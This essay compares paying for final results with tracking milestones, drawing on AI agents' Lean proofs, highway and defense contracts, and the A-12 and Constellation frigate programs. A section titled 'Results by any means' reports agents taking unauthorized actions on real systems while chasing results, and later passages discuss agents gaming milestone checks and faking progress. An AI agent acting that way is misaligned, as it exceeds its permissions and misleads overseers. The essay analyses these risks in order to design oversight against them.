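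| Project | Agents | Time | Length in Lean | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million lines | Occasional high-level instructions |
| Fermat rerun | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | One-seventh of the first proof | A prompt at the start and automatic reminders of the time left |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | Staff engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

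Judging by the result works here because the buyer wants a proof of the stated theorem, and Lean checks exactly that. A wrong proof cannot pass. Once Lean accepts a proof, no later event can make the theorem false, and nobody has to trust the agents' account of their work. A new billing database, by contrast, might pass its acceptance test and still fail when the first annual statements go out. Lean does let a programmer leave a placeholder for a missing step, which would be an easy way to fake progress, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the finished proof contains none.

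The work on finite simple groups also shows a weakness of approving steps. Expert mathematicians had accepted the published proof, yet Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a problem in the published argument for one major component, which they solved by taking another route. An overseer who rewarded agents for following the published steps would have rewarded a flawed argument.

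Someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero. No one could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, since agents could prove the wrong theorem and pass the check.

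For the Fermat project, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts maintain. The classification is harder to confirm, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Xena also examined 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so. Lean has also had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof.

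Both companies also tracked intermediate work. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared graph of intermediate theorems and what depended on them. In the rerun, a program graded 59 intermediate theorems as well as the final one, and Axiom's project had 100 milestones. These projects are therefore good evidence for relying on a strict final check, but they give little reason to ignore intermediate work.

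Milestones are also unusually trustworthy in Lean, because an intermediate theorem has to pass the same check as the final one. A correct theorem can still be useless for the final proof, but in the first Fermat project, the finished proof used 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems that the agents proved.

The check took no account of length, so the longer proof passed even though the rerun showed that one a seventh as long was possible. When Xena's author tried to compile the longer proof, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A buyer who wants a compact or readable result has to include that requirement in the check.

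### Paying for time on highways

Governments can rarely check a purchase as thoroughly as Lean checks a proof, but they can easily see when a road opens. California awarded some highway contracts through auctions that scored bids on both price and completion time. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared these contracts with otherwise similar ones awarded between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished the time-scored projects 30 to 40 percent faster, and the benefit to commuters exceeded the extra construction cost. Because the contracts were not randomly assigned, the comparison depends on how similar the projects were. Lewis and Bajari estimate that using an efficient version of this design for every contract would have gained about 22 percent of total contract value, or $1.14 billion.

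Their second study explains why the form of the incentive matters. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, used daily records from Minnesota, where contractors had a deadline and owed a penalty for each day they were late. In the model, a contractor learns how much work the job needs and then chooses how many hours a day to work. Longer days raise the hourly wage but reduce the time for which the contractor has to rent equipment. The cheapest number of hours per day is:

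hours per day = √((rK + c) / (bL))

Here rK is the daily cost of equipment, L is the size of the crew, b is how fast the hourly wage rises as the day gets longer, and c is the charge for taking one more day. Under a deadline, c is zero for a contractor who expects to finish early, so the contractor has no extra reason to hurry. Many contractors in the data finished exactly on the deadline. If the state charged for every day of construction, c would be positive from the start.

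Lewis and Bajari simulated a contract that charged contractors 10 percent of the cost of traffic delays for each day of work. Compared with no time incentive, it produced an average gain of $267,000 on a $1.2 million contract, while the existing deadline penalties produced about $26,000. It also added little risk, since the standard deviation of payments to contractors was only $12,000.

The Minnesota gains come from a simulation, and the state rarely enforced even its existing penalties, because engineers often waived them once drivers could safely use the road. Paying for speed might also encourage careless work, although the California study found no difference in the number of quality violations between the two kinds of contract. In Minnesota, a project engineer inspects materials and construction during the work. The results therefore support paying for a measurable outcome while someone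 inspects the qualities that the payment does not cover. An agent with a bonus for finishing early would need similar inspection.

### Losses on fixed-price development

The cost of designing a new aircraft is harder to predict than the cost of repaving a road. *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) cites a 2024 report that Boeing had lost $7 billion on the KC-46, an aerial refueling tanker for the US Air Force. Boeing has since said it will no longer bid on fixed-price development contracts. L3Harris refuses such terms when the specifications are not settled, Northrop Grumman has declined to bid on some programs with immature designs, and Lockheed Martin has warned it will walk away from contracts that put too much development risk on industry.

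A supplier might refuse a contract that is profitable on average. Suppose a new aircraft will cost $800 million to develop if the first design works and $1.6 billion if it does not, and the two are equally likely, so the expected cost is $1.2 billion. At a fixed price of $1.3 billion, the supplier makes an average profit of $100 million but has a 50 percent chance of losing $300 million. A company that could not survive that loss will refuse the contract or demand a higher price. The buyer may then do better by taking on some of the risk. Miller and Clift recommend reimbursing costs on very uncertain development work, with an incentive fee that depends on the target cost.

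A fixed price does not make progress reports reliable either. The Navy's Constellation-class frigate had a fixed-price contract, and its design figures were still misleading.

This drawback of paying only for results comes largely from limited capital and aversion to risk, and an agent has neither. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so an agent in the example would gain from taking the contract no matter how often it lost. An AI company that sells finished projects at a fixed price does have capital to lose, and it might refuse uncertain jobs as Boeing does. Uncertain outcomes also make training harder, because when luck decides many results, the algorithm needs more attempts to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

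### When a flaw from week one surfaces in week four

Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in the first week of a four-week project, such as choosing a database design that cannot represent refunds. If nobody notices until the end, the remaining three weeks of work are wasted. The expected loss from late discovery is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 weeks per attempt.

The total delay is longer, because someone has to start again and the next attempt can fail too. If p is the chance of a fatal mistake in each attempt, an average of p / (1 − p) attempts fail before one succeeds. Each failure wastes four weeks without an early check, which a perfect check at the end of week one would reduce to one week. The table gives the expected number of weeks until a good result, including the four weeks of the successful attempt.

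| Chance of a fatal mistake in week one | Check only at the end | Week-one check that catches 80% of mistakes | Perfect week-one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 weeks | 4.1 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| 20% | 5.0 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 4.25 weeks |
| 50% | 8.0 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 5.0 weeks |

An early check saves little time if fatal mistakes are rare, but a lot if half of all attempts go wrong. False alarms reduce the savings. Suppose 20 percent of projects contain a fatal mistake and the check catches 80 percent of those. If the overseer also wrongly stops 10 percent of sound projects, the expected time rises from 4.4 to about 4.6 weeks. At 30 percent, it rises to 5.0 weeks, the same as with no check.

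The calculation does not depend on the worker's capital or attitude to risk, so it applies to agents as much as to shipyards. Agents have one advantage, which is that a buyer can run several copies at once. If two copies made mistakes independently, the chance that both would fail would be 4 percent, though running both would take eight weeks of agent work instead of four. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the benefit is probably smaller. The calculation also leaves out harm done along the way, such as wrong bills the agent has already sent to customers.

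Finding a fatal flaw early depends on testing for it. The Social Security telephone project had milestones for years, but they tracked technical requirements, not whether callers could get through.

### Results by any means

A reward that depends only on the result gives an agent no reason to avoid a harmful or forbidden method that works. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators reported several incidents in which agents pursuing a result took unauthorized actions, some of which affected real systems outside the task. One would expect this behavior from agents rewarded only for results, but the incidents cannot be attributed to outcome-based training alone, because developers train agents with many kinds of reward.

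Firms also have reasons to cut corners, but they face more restraints. A contractor that broke into a customer's computers to get a test result could face prosecution, and its employees might report the plan or refuse to help. An agent has no assets to lose and cannot go to prison. Its developer may be liable, but that restrains the agent only if the developer builds restraints into its training or working environment. So a buyer who ignores methods probably takes a greater risk with an agent than with a firm.

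One response is to restrict the agent's methods separately from judging its result. In the Fermat rerun that Martin describes, each agent worked in an isolated sandbox without internet access. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another system reviewed the agents' actions afterward. The grader looked only at the proofs. This arrangement suits mathematics because a proof requires almost nothing from outside the sandbox. The billing agent needs access to customer records and may have to contact suppliers, so its owner cannot isolate it as completely.

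## The case for watching milestones without rewarding them

A buyer can also check intermediate work without paying for it. The shipyard still tests the engine and the billing agent still moves its first 100,000 records, but the buyer uses the results only to track progress. Supporters argue that a measure is most informative when nobody gains by raising it. A shipyard paid for each finished drawing has a reason to finish the easy ones first, and the number finished then becomes a worse guide to the state of the ship.

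Watching milestones without rewarding them keeps the early warning that a buyer loses by waiting for the final product. The theory behind it comes from economists trying to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employers could measure part of their output.

### Two tasks and one bonus

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking. The paper's model covers any job in which an employer can measure one task well and another badly.

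Suppose a software team builds features, which anyone can count, and also has to make them work together, which is hard to measure. Let f be the days it spends on features and q the days it spends on integration. The team finishes about one feature a day, and its pay is:

pay = w + b × (f + noise)

The fixed wage is w, the bonus per feature is b, and the noise covers luck and counting errors. The team has 10 days, so q = 10 − f, and it finds both kinds of work equally tiring. Moving a day from integration to features raises its expected pay by b without adding effort. If b is above zero, the team earns most by setting f = 10 and q = 0. If b is zero, it has no reason to prefer either task and will divide its time as the buyer asks.

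Now suppose the product is worth f × q thousand dollars, so it needs both features and integration to be worth anything. An even split gives a product worth $25,000. In the strict version of the model, a $1 bonus per feature leads to ten features with no integration, so the product is worth nothing.

Most teams would not go that far for a dollar, because they dislike delivering something broken. Suppose departing from an even split bothers a team as much as losing $50 × (f − 5)². The team then chooses f to maximize b × f − 50 × (f − 5)², which gives f = 5 + b/100.

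| Bonus per feature | Features finished | Days on integration | Value of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| $100 | 6 | 4 | $24,000 |
| $300 | 8 | 2 | $16,000 |
| $500 | 10 | 0 | $0 |

A buyer who compared these four teams by feature count would rank them in exactly the wrong order.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure the other tasks competing for a worker's time, the smaller the bonus on a measurable task should be. In one version of their model, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and the best bonus for punctuality is zero. That can hold even if the homeowner measures punctuality perfectly. The software buyer likewise needs a better measure of integration, and counting features more accurately would not help. A bonus may make people work longer, but in this model all the extra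 effort goes to the paid task.

The result depends on several assumptions. The worker must do a useful amount of work without a bonus, the unmeasured task must be essential, and the tasks must compete. If building features made integration easier, perhaps because both needed the same test environment, a bonus on features could improve both. The worker must also be willing to divide the time sensibly without a bonus. A team that preferred integration and would build only three features without a bonus would produce a product worth $21,000. If it disliked departing from its preferred split as much as the team in the earlier example, a $200 bonus would move it to five features and a product worth $25,000. The general advice is therefore to weaken the bonus, and to drop it only in the extreme case.

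Fast-food chains fit the pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that franchisees pay the chain at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A strong sales bonus could lead a salaried manager to neglect the restaurant, because the manager, unlike a franchisee, doesn't bear the loss in its future value. Other theories could explain the same contrast.

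An AI agent with a fixed computing budget resembles the team with 10 days, since each action it uses on visible features leaves fewer for integration. But a model in training has nothing like the fixed wage. If nothing in training rewards integration, even indirectly, the developer has little reason to expect the model to learn it. So a developer who doesn't reward milestones has to reward something else, such as the finished result or steps that an overseer approves.

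An earlier result by the same economists applies more directly to milestones. They considered a worker who can watch results accumulate and adjust along the way, and showed that under the best contract, pay depends only on the final total, not on the intermediate results. This assumes that steady effort adds up, as it does for a salesperson over a quarter, and that the work always runs to the end. A project with a fatal flaw in its first week meets neither condition. The result is a reason not to pay for milestones, but it leaves out the main benefit of watching them, the chance to stop or correct the work.

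### Measures that respond to the wrong actions

A measure can track value closely for years and still be a poor basis for pay. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than the buyer's objective. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who does not mind risk. One reason is that the worker often knows whether an action is useful but gets the same credit either way.

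Suppose a company's better products have always had more closed bug reports, because careful engineers fix more faults. An engineer can close a report by spending four hours on a repair or two minutes marking it as a duplicate. If the company pays a bonus for each closed report, an engineer can earn 120 bonuses by marking duplicates in the time one repair takes. Closed reports used to track quality because they came from repairs, but the bonus encourages engineers to close them without fixing anything.

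A buyer therefore cannot tell from past data alone whether a measure is safe to reward. The buyer also has to ask what someone could do to raise it, and whether those actions would improve the product. If nobody earns anything by closing reports, engineers have no reason to invent duplicates, and the old relationship is more likely to last.

### Earned value as management information

DoD introduced earned value to inform managers. According to GAO's *Significant Changes Underway in DOD's Earned Value Management Process* (1997), the department issued 35 criteria in 1967 for contractors' own management systems. Contractors had to draw the data they sent to the government from the same systems they used to run the work. A firm has less reason to distort figures it relies on itself, but some buyers have since used those figures to set award fees, which changes that incentive.

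By 1997 the reports were more useful to financial managers and cost estimators than to the program managers they were supposed to alert. The main report could be 60 days old and more than 100 pages long. Of the 15 program managers who answered GAO's questions, ten said the data arrived too late to manage with, and twelve said they already knew about every problem in the reports. The data also showed when work was complete, but not whether it was any good. Contractors avoided improving their systems because any change could bring another government review. Commercial firms that used earned value got simpler reports every week or two.

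The twelve managers' complaint is weaker than it sounds. A program manager usually hears about problems before they reach a monthly report, but senior officials may not. The report's data can still be valuable to the officials who decide whether the program continues, even if the manager learns nothing new from it.

They have to read it, though. In the 1960s, Ernest Fitzgerald, later known for exposing overruns on the C-5 transport aircraft, looked into PERT-Cost, a forerunner of earned value. In a passage quoted by the blog Acquisition Talk, he describes asking Air Force staff what they did with the monthly reports. They mostly filed them, and nobody could remember using one to correct a problem. One expert told him the purpose was "to justify overruns, of course." This is an anecdote from a fierce critic, but it illustrates that nobody learns anything from a measure everyone ignores, even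 if there is little reason to game it.

### When survival depends on the measure

The main objection to this position is that people have a stake in a measure as soon as someone acts on it. If a bad figure can end a program, the supplier may lose years of profit and officials may lose the project their careers depend on. A threshold can distort behavior more than a modest bonus would, because so much depends on whether the figure crosses it.

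The A-12 is the best-documented example. The 1988 development contract had a ceiling price of $4.777 billion, and the two contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, would bear all costs above it. The target profit was $398 million, and the Navy planned to buy hundreds of aircraft. *The A-12 Stealth Bomber* (2013), a case study by Christensen and Boneck for IMA, an association of management accountants, traces the cost figures. In early 1989 the program's lead cost analyst, Debbie D'Angelo, estimated a final cost of $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion in the worst case. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, reported $4.12 billion to his superiors in February and $4.415 billion in May. In July D'Angelo warned that the cost would exceed $5 billion. Elberfeld reported $4.415 billion again in August.

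In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of the A-12 and three other aircraft programs, which put the A-12's survival openly in question. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026), who was a Pentagon cost analyst at the time, describes what followed. Secrecy rules kept his office from seeing the data until March 26, 1990. His supervisor, Gary Christle, then quickly confirmed a colleague's finding that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard this on April 4 and asked the contractors about it. General Dynamics admitted that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, while McDonnell Douglas admitted to no excess. On April 26 Cheney announced that the program would continue.

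The Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.198 billion on May 31. The next day, the contractors told the Navy they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. The Navy terminated the contract the following January.

The optimism was in the forecasts, not in the earned value data. Navy reviews in December 1989 and February 1990 concluded that both contractors were using their control systems properly, and Abba calls the systems excellent. This partly supports the third position, because the monthly figures stayed informative despite the enormous stakes. Milestones that needed a sign-off were less reliable. Air Force Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) quotes the Navy inquiry's finding that the contractors, with the Navy's approval, "fostered the illusion" of having passed internal milestones when they had only postponed critical work.

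It is harder to show that the threat of cancellation caused the optimism. The inquiry, led by Navy lawyer Chester Paul Beach, found that Elberfeld had erred in judgment. Elberfeld said he expected the contractors' performance to improve, and Beach accepted that Elberfeld had repeatedly told superiors about major challenges. But according to Christensen, the inquiry also found that people had suppressed pessimistic projections to protect the program and the careers of key managers.

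The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) shows that the contractors also had money at stake. They received progress payments of 80 percent of allowable costs, but the government reduces such payments once the expected final cost exceeds the ceiling. In September 1990 it began counting only 90.4 percent of the costs, so $100 million of spending brought in about $72 million instead of $80 million. Auditors calculated that the government had already overpaid $227 million by July because the contractors had not used an acceptable cost estimate. The A-12 case shows that a forecast can affect a supplier's cash even without a bonus attached, so it cannot show what happens when survival is the only stake.

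*Cost overrun optimism* (Christensen, 1994) compared predicted and actual overruns on 64 completed defense contracts. Contractors and government offices both underestimated overruns throughout the work, regardless of service, weapon type or contract type. Christensen's companion study, *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, also of 64 contracts, found an average final overrun of 18 percent.

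The optimism appeared on cost-reimbursement contracts as well as fixed-price ones, so fear of bearing the overrun cannot fully explain it. Fear of cancellation could contribute, and so could the confidence of people who take on difficult projects. The studies had no comparison group of programs that were safe from cancellation to help separate the two. The older evidence that cost efficiency mostly worsens after the 20 percent point may not hold for later contracts. In *EAC Evaluation Methods*, Christensen and Templin found that it did not worsen significantly, on average, on contracts completed in the 1990s.

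### Separating information from decisions

The best reply to the objection is to have people with no stake in the program interpret the measure and report directly to whoever decides. GAO draws this lesson from the A-12. Program managers are advocates for their programs and may overlook what outside analysts see. Christle's office needed only days with the data to reach a conclusion the program office had resisted for a year.

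D'Angelo had reached much the same conclusion from inside, but her estimates went through the program manager. Her office's practice was to put only the lowest figure from the standard formula in writing, which her supervisor told the Navy inquiry was meant to give the manager flexibility. Auditing the data would not have solved this. The inquiry recommended that managers report a best case, a worst case and a best estimate. The Defense Logistics Agency, whose staff oversaw work at the contractors' plants, proposed that those staff report to senior acquisition officials as well as to program managers.

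Analysts who are independent of a program may have little influence over it. Abba, a colleague and admirer of Christle, recalls that his office spent two decades under the Pentagon's comptroller, free of pressure from program advocates but too far from the main decision-makers to have much say. After it moved to the acquisition side in 1989, senior officials began asking for its analyses. Even then, Betti discounted the billion-dollar estimate because he saw Christle as "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. The Inspector General later faulted Betti for not making the Navy and the contractors show where Christle's analysis was wrong. Requiring that step before a program continues would give independent analysts some influence without letting them make the decision.

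Analysts also need protection, because people who can lose by reporting bad news have a stake in what the measure shows. According to congressional investigators cited in the IMA case study, D'Angelo and a budget analyst who had warned of a $500 million excess both received lower performance ratings afterward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating tasks by worker, giving the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to another. In the software example, one person could spend five days building features for a bonus while another spent five days on integration for a fixed wage. The bonus would no longer draw time away from integration, but it could still encourage the first person to write features that are hard to integrate. The split therefore works only when the tasks are largely independent.

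A developer of AI agents can separate information from reward more strictly than the Pentagon could. It can record a milestone score and never pass it to the algorithm that adjusts the model, so training does not directly reinforce behavior that raises the score. But a developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best milestone score has still selected for that score, though much less strongly than thousands of training updates would.

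Leaving milestone checks out of the reward also discards information that training could use, a serious loss on long tasks where nearly every attempt fails. One compromise is to reward some checks and hold out others. If scores rise on the rewarded checks but not on the held-out ones, the model may be learning to satisfy the checks rather than do the work. This comparison won't reveal gaming that both sets of checks miss.

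During deployment, the owner still has to decide whether to let a run continue. The A-12's contractors and managers all knew the ceiling price, but an agent's owner can hide both the check and the passing score from the agent, at least until repeated rejections reveal what the check tests.

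## How defense programs inflated earned value and design progress

In the first section's $100 million project, the contractor has spent $60 million and has credit for $45 million of the $50 million of work due. Suppose the plan includes ten design documents that nobody has started, each budgeted at $1 million, and the crediting rule gives half credit for a document when it arrives. If the contractor sends the buyer ten files that each contain only a title page, earned value rises to $50 million at almost no cost.

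The schedule performance index (SPI) rises from 0.90 to 1.0, so the project appears to be on time. The cost performance index (CPI) rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and the forecast of the final cost drops from $133 million to $120 million. The $5 million of false credit takes $13 million off the forecast because the formula applies the higher CPI to the whole project.

The contractor still has to write the documents. At the project's real efficiency, writing them will cost about $13 million but earn only the remaining $5 million of credit, so the CPI will fall again. By then the buyer may have started building from the design.

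### What each technique changes

*Recognizing EVM Gaming* (Majerowicz and Tiffany, 2008) lists fourteen kinds of gaming and data manipulation and works through examples of several. Majerowicz and Tiffany both worked at NASA, and their presentation teaches analysts to spot these methods. It is evidence that people in the field knew about them, but it gives no figures on how often contractors used them.

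The table applies several techniques to the $100 million project. In every row, the project will really cost about $133 million.

| What the contractor does | Earned value | CPI | SPI | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $45 million | 0.75 | 0.90 | $133 million |
| Submits ten empty documents for half credit | $50 million | 0.83 | 1.00 | $120 million |
| Finishes a cheap $5 million package before a hard one | $50 million | 0.78 | 1.00 | $128 million |
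| Moves $5 million of budget from future testing to finished work | $50 million | 0.83 | 0.91 | $120 million |
| Adds $5 million from reserve to finished work | $50 million | 0.83 | 0.91 | $126 million |
| Resets the baseline to a total of $120 million | $60 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | $120 million |

**Generous percent-complete claims** raise earned value without changing actual cost or planned value, so the CPI and SPI rise in proportion. In one of Majerowicz and Tiffany's examples, a contractor has spent 505 by the fourth period and has actually earned 438. Claiming 480 instead raises the CPI from 0.87 to 0.95 and the SPI from 0.88 to 0.96. A reviewer could detect the change because the CPI had fallen in each earlier period, but the CPI for the fourth period alone is now 1.08. However, an engineer who reports a task as 80 percent complete when it is nearer 70 may have made an honest mistake.

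**Doing easy, high-credit work first** requires no false claim. Suppose the contractor has time to finish one more set of drawings before its report, either for the cabins or for the engine room. Each set has a budget of $5 million, but the cabin drawings will cost $4 million and the engine room drawings $9 million. Finishing either set brings the SPI to 1.0, because the index measures how much work has earned credit, regardless of which work it was. The forecast is $128 million if the contractor chooses the cabins and $138 million if it chooses the engine room. A sensible manager might start with the cabins because the engine supplier has not sent its dimensions. The choice is gaming if the engine room is holding up construction and the contractor picks the cabins to improve the report.

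**Counting support hours as progress** can hide trouble in the product itself. Such work is never late, and spending less on it than planned looks like efficiency. Majerowicz and Tiffany give the example of a space project:

| Part of the project | Credit | Spent | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 25,000 | 33,251 | 0.75 |
| Instrument | 67,500 | 175,500 | 0.38 |
| Management and safety support | 75,000 | 35,000 | 2.14 |
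| Whole project | 167,500 | 243,751 | 0.69 |

Without the support work, the CPI would be 0.44. Support makes up 31 percent of the project's budget of 505,000, about twice the share at which GAO advises scrutiny. A forecast from the overall CPI gives a final cost of about 735,000, while separate forecasts for each part add up to 821,000. The savings on support may be real, but they are not evidence of whether the instrument will work.

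**Rewriting the baseline** can change every figure except actual cost. One version moves budget from distant work to work already done. If the contractor shifts $5 million from testing to finished design, earned value rises even though no new design work has been done. Planned value rises too, so the SPI barely changes. The testing team later finds its budget $5 million short.

Another version resets the whole plan after an overrun. The contractor sets earned value and planned value equal to the $60 million already spent, which makes the cost and schedule indices both 1.0, and budgets another $60 million for the rest. Halfway through the remaining work, it will have overspent the new plan by nearly $7 million, but the CPI will still be 0.93 because the first $60 million now counts as exactly on budget. A reset can be legitimate, since an outdated plan is useless to managers. If the contractor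 set the new total at a realistic $133 million, anyone who compared the old and new budgets would see the overrun.

**Using reserves to hide variances** works much the same way. Management reserve is money held outside the baseline for unforeseen work. A contractor can retroactively raise the earned value of an overrun work package by adding reserve to its budget. This also increases the total budget, so the cost forecast falls less than when the money comes from testing.

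Majerowicz and Tiffany also describe how contractors manipulate rates. Contractors charge overhead, such as the cost of buildings, as a percentage of labor cost. Suppose the planned rate is 125 percent and the real rate is 130 percent. On $1,000 of labor, the contractor is $50 over budget. If it credits the work at the real rate but leaves the plan at 125 percent, the report shows no overrun and puts the contractor $50 ahead of schedule. Another example concerns only the forecast. A contractor paying $65.72 per labor hour in February predicts an average of $41.63 for the remaining million hours. At the February rate, the rest of the contract would cost about $24 million more than predicted.

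Other techniques alter the schedule. In one example, a late design pushes the predicted delivery from September 11 to September 18, past the promised date of September 14. The planner reschedules testing to start before the building work ends, which returns the predicted delivery to September 11. Some tests can start early, but nobody has checked whether these can. A contractor can also plan to install a government-supplied part first, though any order would do, and then blame the government for the delay when the part is late.

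### Paying a fee for a good index

An award fee is extra money that depends on how the buyer rates the contractor's performance. Some buyers have based it on earned value indices, which gives the contractor a direct reason to raise those indices.

Majerowicz and Tiffany illustrate this with a contract that pays a fee for a CPI of at least 0.9. After four months the contractor has spent 23,200 and earned 18,000, a CPI of 0.78, and needs 20,880 in earned value to qualify. It adds 3,060 of false credit in January and 400 in December, which raises the CPI to 0.925. January's credit nearly doubles but stays below both the month's plan and its spending, so the monthly totals would not look suspicious, and someone would have to inspect the work to find the false credit.

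They advise buyers to pay for "satisfactory and verifiable completion of milestones" and never to tie award fees to indices. That helps only if the buyer verifies the right thing. The Navy's frigate program gave credit merely for the arrival of design documents, which anyone can confirm.

### The Constellation frigate

In April 2020 the Navy hired Fincantieri Marinette Marine, a Wisconsin shipyard, to design and build the first of a new class of frigates. The Navy planned to buy up to 20 ships for more than $22 billion. To reduce risk, the shipyard would adapt an Italian frigate already in service. The changes required 511 sets of drawings, diagrams and specifications for the functional design, which includes the routes of pipes, cables and ventilation. The shipyard could not finish the 3D model it needed for detailed building instructions until the Navy approved these documents.

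GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) reports that, when measuring design progress, the Navy counted a document as 50 to 75 percent complete as soon as the shipyard submitted it, whatever its quality. If all documents counted equally, the design could have scored 50 to 75 percent before the Navy approved any of them. Navy engineering officials told GAO that some documents arrived largely incomplete, and a few had no design content. The Navy still credited these as 50 percent complete. The officials thought the shipyard had submitted them to meet contract deadlines.

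The measure gave partial credit when a document arrived, which is poor evidence of how much of the drawing is finished. Program officials defended it by arguing that partial credit showed more than a count of drawings approved and not approved. They were partly right, because a drawing that needs one last correction is much further along than one nobody has started.

The Navy relied on these figures when it approved the start of construction in August 2022. The Secretary of the Navy certified to Congress that the functional design was complete. GAO accepts that the Navy met the legal requirement, which let the Navy choose its own measure, but the design was unfinished by the standards of leading commercial shipbuilders. In July 2022, the shipyard was working through more than 170 critical comments from the Navy on one of the 26 documents supporting the ship's structural design.

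A year later, in August 2023, the program reported that the functional design was 92 percent complete, according to GAO. By February 2024 the Navy had approved only 168 of the 511 documents, or 33 percent. The approved share understates progress because it excludes work on documents close to approval. But a corrected measure put the design at 70 percent in December 2024, so the 92 percent reported in 2023 was still much too high.

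The unfinished design delayed the ship. By September 2023 the shipyard had completed 3.6 percent of construction, against a planned 35.5 percent. In July 2022 the shipyard expected to close 47 priority documents by January 2023, but by October 2023 the list had grown to 70 and only 15 were closed. The expected delivery date slipped from April 2026 to December 2027 and then to 2029, about three years late.

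The Navy kept ordering ships in the meantime, including the fifth and sixth in May 2024, the month GAO published its criticism. Oakley told Congress in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (2026) that the Navy had exercised options worth more than $3.4 billion for six ships before the design was complete.

In November 2025 the Navy cut the planned Constellation frigate class from 20 ships to two and terminated work on the other four under contract. The first ship was about 12 percent complete. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026) quotes Navy Secretary John Phelan's explanation that the frigate cost 80 percent as much as a destroyer and had 60 percent of its capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of July 2026 calls the cut a predictable result of a flawed acquisition strategy. By then the two remaining ships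 were also under review for possible termination.

The misleading measure was only one cause of these problems. Adapting the Italian design also proved much harder than the Navy expected. According to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Navy's design once had about 85 percent in common with the Italian one but ended with less than 15 percent. By July 2025 the ship was more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated. The Navy also cited worker shortages and supply problems as causes of delays across its shipbuilding programs.

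People disagree about who was responsible for the changes. Senator Roger Wicker, quoted in Sandboxx's *The Navy may never build any Constellation-class frigates*, blamed "acquisition malpractice" by the Navy and said almost 70 percent of the requirements had changed since the contract. The Navy had said in 2021 that the shipyard proposed the main differences from the Italian ship and that these were agreed before the contract.

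The inflated score probably made it easier for the Navy to approve and defend starting construction of the frigate too early, but an accurate score might not have stopped it. The Navy's own engineers knew that some of the frigate's documents were empty, and buyers in a hurry sometimes go ahead even when they know the design is incomplete. Oakley describes a Coast Guard icebreaker whose builder received approval to start construction without a complete design, which contributed to a nine-year delay.

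The shipyard also seems to have had little to gain under the contract from starting early. The government would pay 70 percent of any overrun on the first ship up to a ceiling of 120 percent of the target cost, and the shipyard would generally pay the rest. By December 2023 the estimated cost had passed the ceiling. A shipyard that expected this would have wanted a finished design before cutting steel. The empty documents look more like a way to meet the next deadline than a plan to profit from a premature start.

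### Lockheed Martin's Fort Worth division

A rule the buyer had chosen inflated the frigate's score. At Lockheed Martin's military aircraft division in Fort Worth, Texas, inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the Pentagon, found fault with the contractor's own measuring system. They looked mainly at the F-35, F-22 and F-16 fighter programs. A watchdog group obtained their November 2007 report and published its main findings the following year in the Project On Government Oversight's *Pentagon*.

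The inspectors found that the division failed 19 of the 32 guidelines for earned value systems. A failed guideline can mean poor planning or record-keeping, so it does not prove that any reported figure was false. But they did find that Lockheed had inappropriately used management reserve "to alter internal and subcontract performance levels and overruns," which is the reserve technique from the table.

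The review team also found that Lockheed had overbilled the government by about $267 million over five years for award fees wrongly paid to subcontractors. The Project On Government Oversight attributes this to weak internal accounting and does not connect the fees to inflated indices, so the overbilling is a separate problem from the use of reserves.

Lockheed repaid the money and adopted a plan to meet the guidelines. Such plans could take a long time. Bell Helicopter had failed for two years to pass a similar review, and the Pentagon had withheld $27.9 million from it.

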